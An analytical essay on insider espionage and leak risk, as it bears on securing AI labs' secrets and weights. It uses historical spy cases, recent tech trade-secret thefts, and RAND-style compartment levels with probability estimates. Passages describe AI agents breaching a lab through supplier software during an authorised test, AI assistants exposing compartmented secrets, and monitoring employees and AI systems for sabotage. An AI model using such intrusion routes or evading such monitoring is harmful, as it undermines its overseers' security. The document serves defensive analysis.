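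Hanssen began spying in 1979, three years after he joined the FBI. He sat for hours in a New York file room reading Soviet cases that had nothing to do with his work, and no one checked. Later he searched the FBI's computer system for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003) found that in 25 years the FBI reinvestigated his background once and never gave him a lie-detector test. The FBI spent years looking for a spy at the CIA and identified Hanssen only after it obtained information about him in 2000. He had exposed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

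The government vetted all of these people but did not watch them closely enough afterwards, although it had the money and legal powers to do so. A national project could use the same powers, so much would depend on whether its managers checked their own logs and acted on complaints about valued colleagues.

### Watching people after they are hired

Many spies were loyal when they joined, so a background check at hiring could not have found a plan to spy. Ames had worked at the CIA for 23 years before he approached the KGB, and half of the offenders since 1990 that Herbig studied were at least 40 when they began spying.

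The government has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of records such as arrests and debts. Continuous vetting covered about four million clearance holders by January 2025, according to Government Executive's *Officials say federal employee background check system overhaul is finally on the right track* (2025). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* cites an official estimate that the change reveals problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk jobs. Continuous vetting might well have flagged Ames's finances, though not those of Hanssen, who lived modestly.

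For every 100 people enrolled, the system produces about 1.13 new alerts that call for action each quarter, so a project of 5,000 would get about 226 a year. At the measured rate of spying, the project would have one spy every 400 years, or one for every 90,000 alerts. Even if its staff were 100 times as likely to spy, investigators would handle about 900 alerts for each spy, and the spy might not set off any of them. The alerts therefore can't serve as a spy detector, but they are still useful for finding employees in trouble before someone else does.

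### Volunteers, recruits and motives

Of the 207 offenders Herbig could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends recruited 22 and relatives recruited eight. Nearly three-quarters of the 207 cases therefore did not start with an approach by a foreign service. This makes project size matter more than it would if foreign officers had to find and approach each spy.

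Recruitment by friends also violates the basic model's assumption that people act independently. Velazquez befriended a fellow student, Ana Montes, and recruited her to spy for Cuba. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied from within the agency until 2001. Recruitment could spread in the same way through a lab whose researchers studied together and share houses.

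Money was the sole or main motive for 102 of the 209 people, and loyalty to another country or cause for 52. Resentment, usually about work, drove 27. Money was the main motive for 63 percent of offenders in the 1980s, but since 1990 it has been the main motive for 37 percent and such loyalty for 36 percent. Most spies have earned little, and 34 of the 50 recent offenders whose payments are known received nothing. Four people in the study made a million dollars or more. A rival AI developer might pay far more for a valuable file than the KGB did.

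Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all of which began before 1980. This seems to count against Harris and Harris's worry about China pressuring researchers through their relatives. China has been the most frequent recipient since 1990, with 15 attempted or successful transfers against nine for Russia, yet threats hardly appear in the record. However, the study covers only American citizens, and the clearance process asks about foreign relatives and turns some applicants away. Many of the labs' foreign-born researchers would never have been in the population PERSEREC studied. Coercion may also be undercounted because victims of blackmail have a strong reason to stay silent.

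The authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 before they passed anything, often because the FBI watches foreign embassies and sends its own agents to pose as buyers. This protection helps whoever owns the secret, since the FBI can watch embassies for a private lab's employees as easily as for civil servants.

### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting produces sensitive records that must themselves be protected. Applicants for clearances fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses, and investigators add what they learn from neighbours and former employers. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, kept these records for most federal agencies. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million who had not applied themselves, mostly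 applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China for the theft.

A foreign service can use such files to choose whom to approach and what to offer or threaten. It can also look for undercover officers by checking which supposed diplomats lack the records that ordinary diplomats have. Victims cannot change their fingerprints or family history as they could a stolen password.

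A national AI project would probably hold a file of this kind on every important researcher in the country. If separate labs did their own vetting, a hacker would have to break into each one to get the same files, although the least secure lab might be easier to enter than a government system. If the government vetted staff for several labs, the files would be in one place again. Some of the danger therefore comes from government clearances, and a project could reduce it only by collecting less, deleting old records, or storing the files as carefully as the secrets the vetting is meant to protect.

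## Thefts from technology companies and AI labs

Most of the cases in Herbig's study involved government secrets. AI labs are private companies whose engineers have passed only ordinary background checks and can leave for a competitor at any time, so thefts from other technology companies are a closer comparison. Courts have convicted Levandowski and Ding, the first two people in the table. The other three accounts come from an employer or from prosecutors.

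| Person and company | What the person could reach | What left, or allegedly left | Discovery | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski, a leader of Google's self-driving project (about 60,000 employees) | The project's technical files | About 14,000 files, by the company's count | About a year later, partly through a supplier's stray email | Guilty plea to one count in 2020, 18 months, then a pardon |
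| Linwei Ding, software engineer at Google (over 160,000) | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Over 2,000 pages | 19 months after the first upload, when Google heard about his start-up | Seven theft convictions in 2026, a year less a day |
| An early engineer at xAI (a two-year-old start-up) | xAI's confidential research files | Files copied to personal storage | About two weeks, through a review of logs | Civil suit from August 2025 |
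| A former TSMC engineer and two colleagues still there (over 80,000) | The 2-nanometre chip process | Photographs of process documents | Up to two years, through routine monitoring | Indictment in August 2025 |
| An engineering lead at OpenAI (several thousand) | The office, including a room that executives used | Nothing, as far as investigators know | Less than a week, through a sweep for listening devices | Criminal charge in October 2026, not-guilty plea |

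### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential material about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models that ran on it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied the files' contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

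Around the time he started, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He later founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan. One of its documents said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of his American office so that he seemed to be at work.

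Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he copied more files to another personal account. A company investigator questioned him within six days. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything. Google did not find the 500 earlier files until 29 December, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched for evidence the day before the flight.

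In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, ruling that no rational jury could have concluded that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

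Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, according to The Standard, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also repay more than $189,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctioned entities are Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

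The two sides disagreed about how much damage Ding could have done. Prosecutors said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyer replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In a filing for a new trial, Ding's lawyers said the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven (MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026)).

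The prosecution and defence also disagreed about how widely Google had shared the secrets. According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees whose jobs required them. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. If the defence was right about even a few of the documents, N for those documents was roughly the whole company. A group of 160,000 people would produce one leak about every 12 years at the rate for government clearance holders, or 16 a year at the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000.

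### Convictions at Waymo and ASML

Levandowski helped lead the Google project that became the self-driving car company Waymo. He downloaded the files weeks before he resigned in January 2016, then founded a self-driving truck company that Uber bought within months. Waymo grew more suspicious in December 2016, when a supplier accidentally included a Waymo employee in an email about a circuit board for Uber that closely resembled Waymo's own.

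Uber settled Waymo's civil suit in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He sentenced Levandowski to prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay $756,499 in restitution. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had gone to prison.

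ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing information about chipmaking to Russia in breach of sanctions. He had also worked for the chipmaker NXP, and the information came from both companies. Changing employers can give a spy access to more secrets, just as moving between Manhattan Project sites helped Fuchs and Koval learn more about the atomic bomb.

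### Accusations at xAI, TSMC and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its early engineers in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and copied confidential files from his work laptop three days before he resigned. It also alleges that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide what he had done, and that he admitted the copying when the company confronted him. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026, because it described what the former employees had done and not what OpenAI had done.

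TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, discovered in mid-2025 that employees had been opening files on its new 2-nanometre process without good reason. Taiwanese prosecutors said that a former engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, which sells TSMC chipmaking equipment, asked two former colleagues for information that would help his new employer win orders, and photographed the documents. The requests began in the second half of 2023, so if the prosecutors are right, TSMC missed them for up to two years despite being famous for its secrecy. The prosecutors asked for sentences of seven to 14 years.

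The OpenAI case involves a hidden recorder rather than stolen files. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company team found the device on 30 September 2026 while sweeping a conference room for bugs. Executives often discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government in that room. Someone had plugged the recorder into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. OpenAI said it had strong encryption and could send out data in a way designed to escape monitoring.

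The FBI accuses an engineering lead who had joined the company in 2025. It says he spent the previous week asking a chatbot, through his spouse's account, how to build and encrypt audio recorders. It also says he used a "productivity tool", probably an internal one, to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. RAND's researchers had warned that internal AI assistants could reveal things employees had no need to know. Even a seemingly harmless room schedule could help someone plant a microphone.

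OpenAI suspended his network access and put him on leave, but delayed dismissing him to avoid disrupting the investigation. According to the FBI, he went back to the conference room on 5 October, and around the same day he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder elsewhere in the office. Forlini calls this a breakdown in security, though the company may have accepted some risk to help the FBI gather evidence. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, and neither the company nor the FBI has found evidence that any recordings got out.

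### Intrusions through suppliers

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting office Musk led, had founded Cathedral months earlier. It was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources, IT and administration. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

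Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of these systems. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day" (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. The exposed systems held some customers' contact details and basic account records. They did not give access to source code, weights or customers' conversations with the models.

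The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. A draft of Cathedral's report says the defences around the country's most sensitive technology lag seriously behind new methods of attack. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both positions come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

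Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. The most useful opinion may come from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the newspaper's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to company systems are a problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

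Anthropic's weights were apparently safe, but its insights may have been less secure, since staff discuss research on Slack. It isn't clear from public accounts how technical the messages were, or how many of them the agents could have read. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could get in, China might not be far behind.

Suppliers were also involved in an earlier incident. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of Discord users, one of whom had links to a supplier, got access to it on the day of its debut. According to Tom's Hardware, they guessed the model's online location from the naming patterns Anthropic had used for earlier models. They had learned these patterns from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits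 people to give feedback on AI systems. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source software tool.

The breach did not require any Anthropic employee to betray the company. The group used the model but did not obtain its weights, so the harm ended when Anthropic cut off their access. But the incident suggests that a supplier, or one of its own suppliers, can give intruders a way in without having access to the secret itself, if it knows how the lab names and stores things.

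### Seniority and access

Levandowski was the only one of the five who was clearly a leader in his field. Ding was one software engineer among thousands, and the xAI engineer and the TSMC employees also had technical jobs. Most of them allegedly copied material that their work allowed them to open. This fits a 2011 review for the security company Symantec, in which the psychologists Eric Shaw and Harley Stock reported that most people who stole intellectual property held technical posts and about three-quarters took material they were authorised to see.

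If the FBI is right, the OpenAI case extends the risk to people with no authorised access. An engineering lead did not need permission to hear executives' conversations if he could enter their meeting room beforehand. For anything people discuss aloud, N therefore includes everyone who can get into the building, including cleaners and visitors' escorts. RAND had added listening from inside the premises to its list of attacks three months earlier.

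A lab that watches only its senior researchers would have missed most of these people. But Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and there is no suggestion that he could have copied the weights of Google's best model.

### Job moves and conversation

Levandowski, Ding and the xAI engineer were planning to take a new job or start a company when they copied files, and the TSMC engineer had already changed employers. Shaw and Stock found that about 65 percent of people who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own business. More than half stole within a month of leaving. Only about a fifth had been recruited by an outsider who wanted the information.

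This pattern arises partly because companies often review an employee's recent downloads when the employee resigns, while a thief who stays in the job may never be checked. Google searched Ding's history only after he had resigned and it had heard about his start-up. If he had stopped uploading in May 2023 and kept quiet, his theft of the first 500 files might still be undiscovered.

People who change jobs lawfully probably spread more knowledge than thieves do. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join another. Trade secret law still forbids the researcher to take files or disclose specific secrets, but the researcher will remember which experiments failed.

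Suppose that 1,000 people at a lab know a technique and 5 percent of them join competitors each year. Even if only 1 in 100 of those 50 people disclosed the technique, it would leak about once every two years. Theft at an annual rate of 1 in 10,000 people would cause about one leak every ten years. A lab with excellent protection against spies could therefore still lose its insights to competitors when staff change jobs.

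*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a 1985 paper by the economist Edwin Mansfield, surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through engineers who changed jobs, informal contacts, professional meetings, suppliers and customers. Mansfield studied industries such as chemicals and machinery, and AI researchers change jobs and talk to each other at least as readily as engineers in those industries. When better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, a rival that learns everything a year late stays about threefold behind in algorithms.

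When researchers legally change jobs, most move between American companies, which does little direct harm to a government that mainly fears China. But some go to Chinese companies. In 2025 ByteDance put a former Google DeepMind research leader in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. These hires were legal, so restrictions on theft alone would not have affected them. A company that can hire someone who understands a technique also has less reason to steal files about it.

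### Company size and insider incidents

A leaked internal Google document offers a rare look at how misconduct changes as a company grows. It counted the employees Google had fired for security-related misconduct, and Joseph Cox of the technology site Motherboard reported on it in 2021. The table compares those firings with the year-end headcount of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Year | Employees | Firings | Firings per 10,000 employees |
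|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 98,771 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 118,899 | 26 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 135,301 | 36 | 2.7 |

The workforce grew by 37 percent, while the number of firings doubled. In 2020, 86 percent of the allegations involved mishandling confidential information, for example by sending it to outsiders. The apparent rise in p with N could be chance, because the numbers are so small, or Google may have become better at catching people. Most of the cases were probably much less serious than Ding's. Still, firings in the low single digits per 10,000 employees each year were normal at a large, well-defended technology company. That rate is close to Grimes's highest estimate and hundreds of times the rate of known spying among clearance holders, although the clearance figure counts only serious crimes.

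The research firm Ponemon Institute surveyed about 1,000 IT and security staff at 278 organisations for its *2022 Cost of Insider Threats* report, which the security company Proofpoint sponsored. The organisations had suffered 6,803 insider incidents in a year. Those with more than 75,000 employees spent an average of $22.7 million dealing with these incidents, and those with fewer than 500 spent $8.1 million. The largest organisations were at least 150 times the size of the smallest but spent less than three times as much.

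This could mean that risk per person falls steeply as organisations grow, but the study can't establish that because Ponemon included only organisations that had already had an incident. Almost any firm of 75,000 people would qualify, but a small firm would qualify only if it had been unlucky or careless, so the comparison exaggerates the risk at small firms. The amounts are also respondents' estimates of cost, not counts of stolen secrets. Negligence caused 56 percent of the incidents, and employees or contractors with criminal intent caused 26 percent.

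Neither source gives the number of people who had access to the stolen information, which the basic model requires. Such a number came out at Ding's trial only because his lawyers had a reason to prove that Google had been careless.

### Thefts that never become public

All of this evidence comes from people whom companies caught, several of them by luck. Waymo benefited from a supplier's mistake, and Google heard about Ding's pitch in Beijing. TSMC may have missed up to two years of requests before its monitoring picked them up. An employee who memorises a technique and passes it on in conversation leaves no downloads to review, so the public record probably overstates the importance of copied files relative to conversation.

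Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the thefts they do discover. Publicity can frighten customers and investors, and a lawsuit may force a company to describe the secret it wants to protect. ASML told investors in early 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but it didn't name the person and said the theft was not material to its business. Private start-ups don't publish shareholder reports, where even a limited disclosure like this could appear. Some companies settle with the employee or the new employer before anyone files a complaint, and outsiders can't estimate how often this happens.

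Legal requirements also limit which thefts lead to convictions. Prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the company took reasonable care of it, so cases involving the most careless companies may be the weakest. An espionage charge also requires proof of intent to benefit a foreign state. Ding's prosecutors could not prove this, even with his investor presentations and his application to a Shanghai government talent programme. An AI lab employee recruited by a state would probably leave less evidence than Ding did.

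## What dividing a project into compartments protects, and what it costs

Ding and Levandowski's jobs already gave them access to the files they took. A lab that cannot predict which employee will steal can still limit how much each one can take. Compartments do this by reducing how many people can reach any one secret, even if the workforce stays the same size.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see compartments as the biggest difference between guarding insights and guarding weights, because insights come in many categories, each needed by some employees. A lab might separate new model architectures from methods of preparing training data, or research prototypes from the systems that serve customers. It might also isolate techniques that bear on dangerous capabilities. The RAND team leaves the choice of boundaries to each developer. It would prefer labs to keep all their insights in one guarded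 place, but thinks this is extremely difficult, so it treats compartments as a compromise.

### RAND's levels and one researcher's request

The RAND team explains its scheme using an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. The company's training team has found a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that trains a model with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but she does not need the recipe itself.

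With no compartments, she asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. She downloads it to her laptop. A thief who got into any of their accounts would have the recipe, and the company could not tell how many copies exist.

At ISL1, the company has ordinary IT security. It encrypts and logs messages and checks everyone's identity at login, but any logged-in employee can open the training team's files. Dr. Chen reads the full recipe there, and so could anyone who tricked one employee out of a password.

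Need-to-know sharing begins at ISL2, as a custom. Only the training team and people with an explicit reason can open the team's files. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the training team's leader, who sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder in her account would find the summary and her own team's work, but not the training recipe. This protection depends on managers' judgement, since an obliging team leader could still send everything.

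ISL3 replaces the custom with formal lists that software enforces. Each compartment has a list of authorised people, its own nondisclosure agreement and a codeword that reveals nothing about the work. For example, the training team might be ALPINE and the data team SUMMIT. If a researcher cleared for ALPINE sends SUMMIT a sanitised summary through a channel that logs the transfer, the monitoring software raises an alert, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from several compartments would set off a series of these alerts. The alerts are useful only if somebody follows them up. The FBI could have seen Hanssen's searches for his own name, but it did not look.

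At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys. Access lists alone may not stop an intruder who controls the servers, but with separate keys, even one with complete control of SUMMIT's servers learns nothing about ALPINE. Two ALPINE staff have to approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark, so if it turns up at a competitor, investigators can trace it to a particular transfer and recipient. Her computer's operating system tags any document she makes from the summary and restricts where she can send it. An employee planted in one compartment by a foreign state should be unable to get into the others.

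ISL5 adds physical and staffing separation. ALPINE and SUMMIT work in separate shielded facilities, with different equipment suppliers and no network between them. Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff working in pairs hand it over on removable media. Nobody can belong to two top compartments at once, and people who transfer must wait out a cooling-off period. Staff may also have to live on site and accept limits on travel. A foreign intelligence service that wanted both teams' secrets would need to recruit someone in each compartment.

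Dr. Chen gets much the same answer at every level from ISL2 to ISL5. The higher levels protect it against more capable thieves, but she waits longer and more people have to work on her request.

### The chance of losing everything

The basic leak model gives a rough idea of what compartments achieve. Suppose a project of 6,000 people has a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year and has to keep its secrets for three years. If everyone can see everything, the expected number of leaks is 1.8, the chance of at least one is 83 percent, and any leak could give away all the secrets.

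If the project is divided into three equal compartments, each has 2,000 people and a 45 percent chance of a leak. A thief gets everything only if all three leak, and the chance of that is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 9 percent. With six compartments of 1,000 people, each has a 26 percent chance of a leak, and the chance that all six leak is about 0.03 percent.

The chance of any leak stays at 83 percent, because the same 6,000 people still hold secrets. The last column of the table assumes that the secrets are spread evenly across compartments and that a leaker gives away everything in a compartment.

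| Arrangement | Something leaks | Everything leaks | Average share of secrets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Three compartments | 83% | 9% | 45% |
| Six compartments | 83% | 0.03% | 26% |
| Six compartments, with 200 people who see everything | 83% | 6% | 30% |

A project with six compartments will therefore probably lose the secrets of at least one. It has a 35 percent chance of losing exactly one compartment's secrets, a 30 percent chance of losing two, and an 18 percent chance of losing three or more.

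These results depend heavily on the leak rate and the length of time. The chance of losing all six compartments rises from 0.03 percent over three years to 6 percent over ten. At the rate of known spying at Los Alamos, about 8 in 10,000 a year, the chance over three years is 57 percent.

The calculation also multiplies the chances together, which is valid only if compartments leak independently. But the whole project could have either a good security culture or a bad one with 19 times the leak rate. If each is equally likely, the chance of losing all six compartments is 0.34 percent, about eleven times higher than with independent leaks at the same average rate. A shared supplier could also link the compartments, which is why ISL5 calls for separate suppliers. A foreign service that already has one part of a secret also has a reason to go after the others.

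### The people who see several compartments

An AI model's architecture, training data and training method have to work together, so some researchers have to know about all three. Executives choose between projects, and administrators may run systems that several teams use.

If 200 of the 6,000 people can see everything, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one of them leaks over three years, which could expose the whole project. This risk is nearly 200 times the risk of total loss with six sealed compartments. Dividing the project into 60 compartments instead of six would not help, because the same 200 people would still see everything. To keep the risk of total loss below 1 percent, no more than about 33 people could have this access.

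The cross-compartment staff may also be more likely to leak than their colleagues. They are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, although they may be the best paid and most carefully vetted. If these 200 people leaked at five times the ordinary rate, roughly the ratio between Top Secret clearance holders and others, the chance of total loss would be 26 percent.

Staff who move between compartments also weaken the boundaries. If a tenth of each compartment's staff moved to another every year and remembered what they had learned, the chance of losing any given compartment's secrets over three years would rise from 26 to 29 percent. A cooling-off period delays the transfer, but people still remember the secrets.

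Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this problem, and at ISL5 they ban cross-compartment staff from the most sensitive compartments. They call the ban particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A lab that followed the ban strictly would have to build a model that nobody on its staff fully understood.

Like staff who work across compartments, AI assistants could carry secrets between them. Fortune (2026) describes this problem at intelligence agencies, which give analysts secrets only when they need them. If an agency trains one assistant on all of its files, the assistant may reveal any of those secrets to an analyst who asks in the right way. A lab could have the same problem if it trained a coding assistant on all its research. RAND's scheme calls for controls on the use of insights as training data starting at ISL2,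 and bans coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems at ISL4. A lab could also run a separate assistant for each compartment, but each would then have less information about the rest of the project.

The same difficulty affects monitoring. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by employees or AI systems. These records could expose someone like Ding much earlier. But they would also put information from every team in one place, so the people and AI systems able to read them in full would count as cross-compartment staff.

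Conversation can also expose secrets that compartments are meant to keep apart. Officials say the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI wanted to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Executives from different parts of a company meet to discuss work that their staff keep separate, so one microphone in the right room could collect secrets from several compartments.

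### Long recipes, compact ideas and weights

Compartments work best for a secret with many parts, such as a long training recipe, where a lab can give each part to a different team. If a thief needed all six parts of a recipe, dividing it would cut the chance of a successful theft from 83 percent to 0.03 percent, ignoring staff who work across compartments. The true benefit is smaller, because a thief with three parts would still save some work. The average share of secrets lost, which falls from 83 to 26 percent, is a more cautious measure.

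A compact insight can't be divided this way. If a new technique takes three sentences to explain, everyone who uses it has to know all three. Confining it to one compartment of 1,000 people lowers the chance of a leak from 83 to 26 percent, because 5,000 fewer people know it. The other five compartments add no further protection, since one leaker in the right compartment can pass on the whole idea. The only way to reduce the chance further is to tell fewer people. If 50 people know it, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate of dozens, the chance falls to 1.5 percent, though many techniques need more people than that to apply them.

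Sanitised summaries are also riskier when the secret is a simple idea. A reader learns almost nothing from Dr. Chen's summary about the code behind a long recipe. But if the secret were one simple trick, a good researcher might guess it from a summary of what it improved and with which data.

A compartment can protect some ideas only until release, because customers can sometimes work them out from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an insight that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI kept its first such model, o1, in a closed compartment during development. After the release in 2024, everyone could see that the approach worked, though not exactly how OpenAI had trained the model.

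Weights are different, because a lab gains little by dividing one file among subject teams. A model has to be whole when it runs, so the machines that run it stay exposed even if the lab stores the file in separately encrypted pieces. Giving each model its own key still helps, because someone with access to an old model then cannot also copy the new one.

Requiring two people to approve every copy would do more. If any one of 50 people can copy the weights, the chance of a theft over three years is 1.5 percent at the illustrative leak rate. If two of them must approve each copy, both would have to be disloyal, and the chance falls to about 0.01 percent, without counting the difficulty of finding each other. The rule helps less against hackers who steal both people's credentials or get around the approval system.

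Compartments can also separate the people who can copy the weights from those who know how the lab built the model. An insider who stole the weights would then be less able to help a rival train the model's successor. The thief could still learn something about ALPINE's work from the weights themselves.

### What the labs have done

OpenAI has the best-known internal compartments. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "tenting", which limits employees to the projects they have clearance for. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tents separated code, data and even conversations. For example, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff working on o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

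OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, and kept internal systems off the internet unless someone had approved a connection. These measures resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4, but the accounts do not show that OpenAI had fully met either level.

Reports differ on why OpenAI tightened its rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI accused it of training on ChatGPT's answers, a method called distillation. According to an excerpt in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a person close to the security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous". OpenAI told reporters that it was not responding to any one incident. Compartments would protect the research behind the model, but they would not stop distillation, which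 needs only the answers that paying customers can get.

Anthropic has said more about network isolation than about internal need-to-know rules. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running work in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had put little effort into the matching physical protections, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

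Anthropic also shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The public version leaves out details that might help attackers understand the company's current defences. Anthropic publishes goals because many departments have to work together to meet them, which is the usual argument against compartments. If Anthropic has about 5,000 staff, the unredacted roadmap has a 39 percent chance of leaking within a year at the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, although it would help a thief far less than a training recipe would.

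The Decoder also reports that some DeepSeek employees have had to hand over their passports. RAND reserves its strictest travel restrictions for ISL5, so DeepSeek may have adopted one of the harshest measures on RAND's list without the others. Passport rules make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet staff abroad and for staff to leave for a foreign competitor, but they do not limit how much each employee knows.

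### The price in research speed

People on the Manhattan Project also argued about secrecy and speed. Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir that restricting people to their own jobs was the heart of security and also made the project more efficient by keeping them focused. Many of his scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, complained that the restrictions held the work back. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks. Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed the work with Compton in Chicago, and Condon called the concern with security "morbidly depressing".

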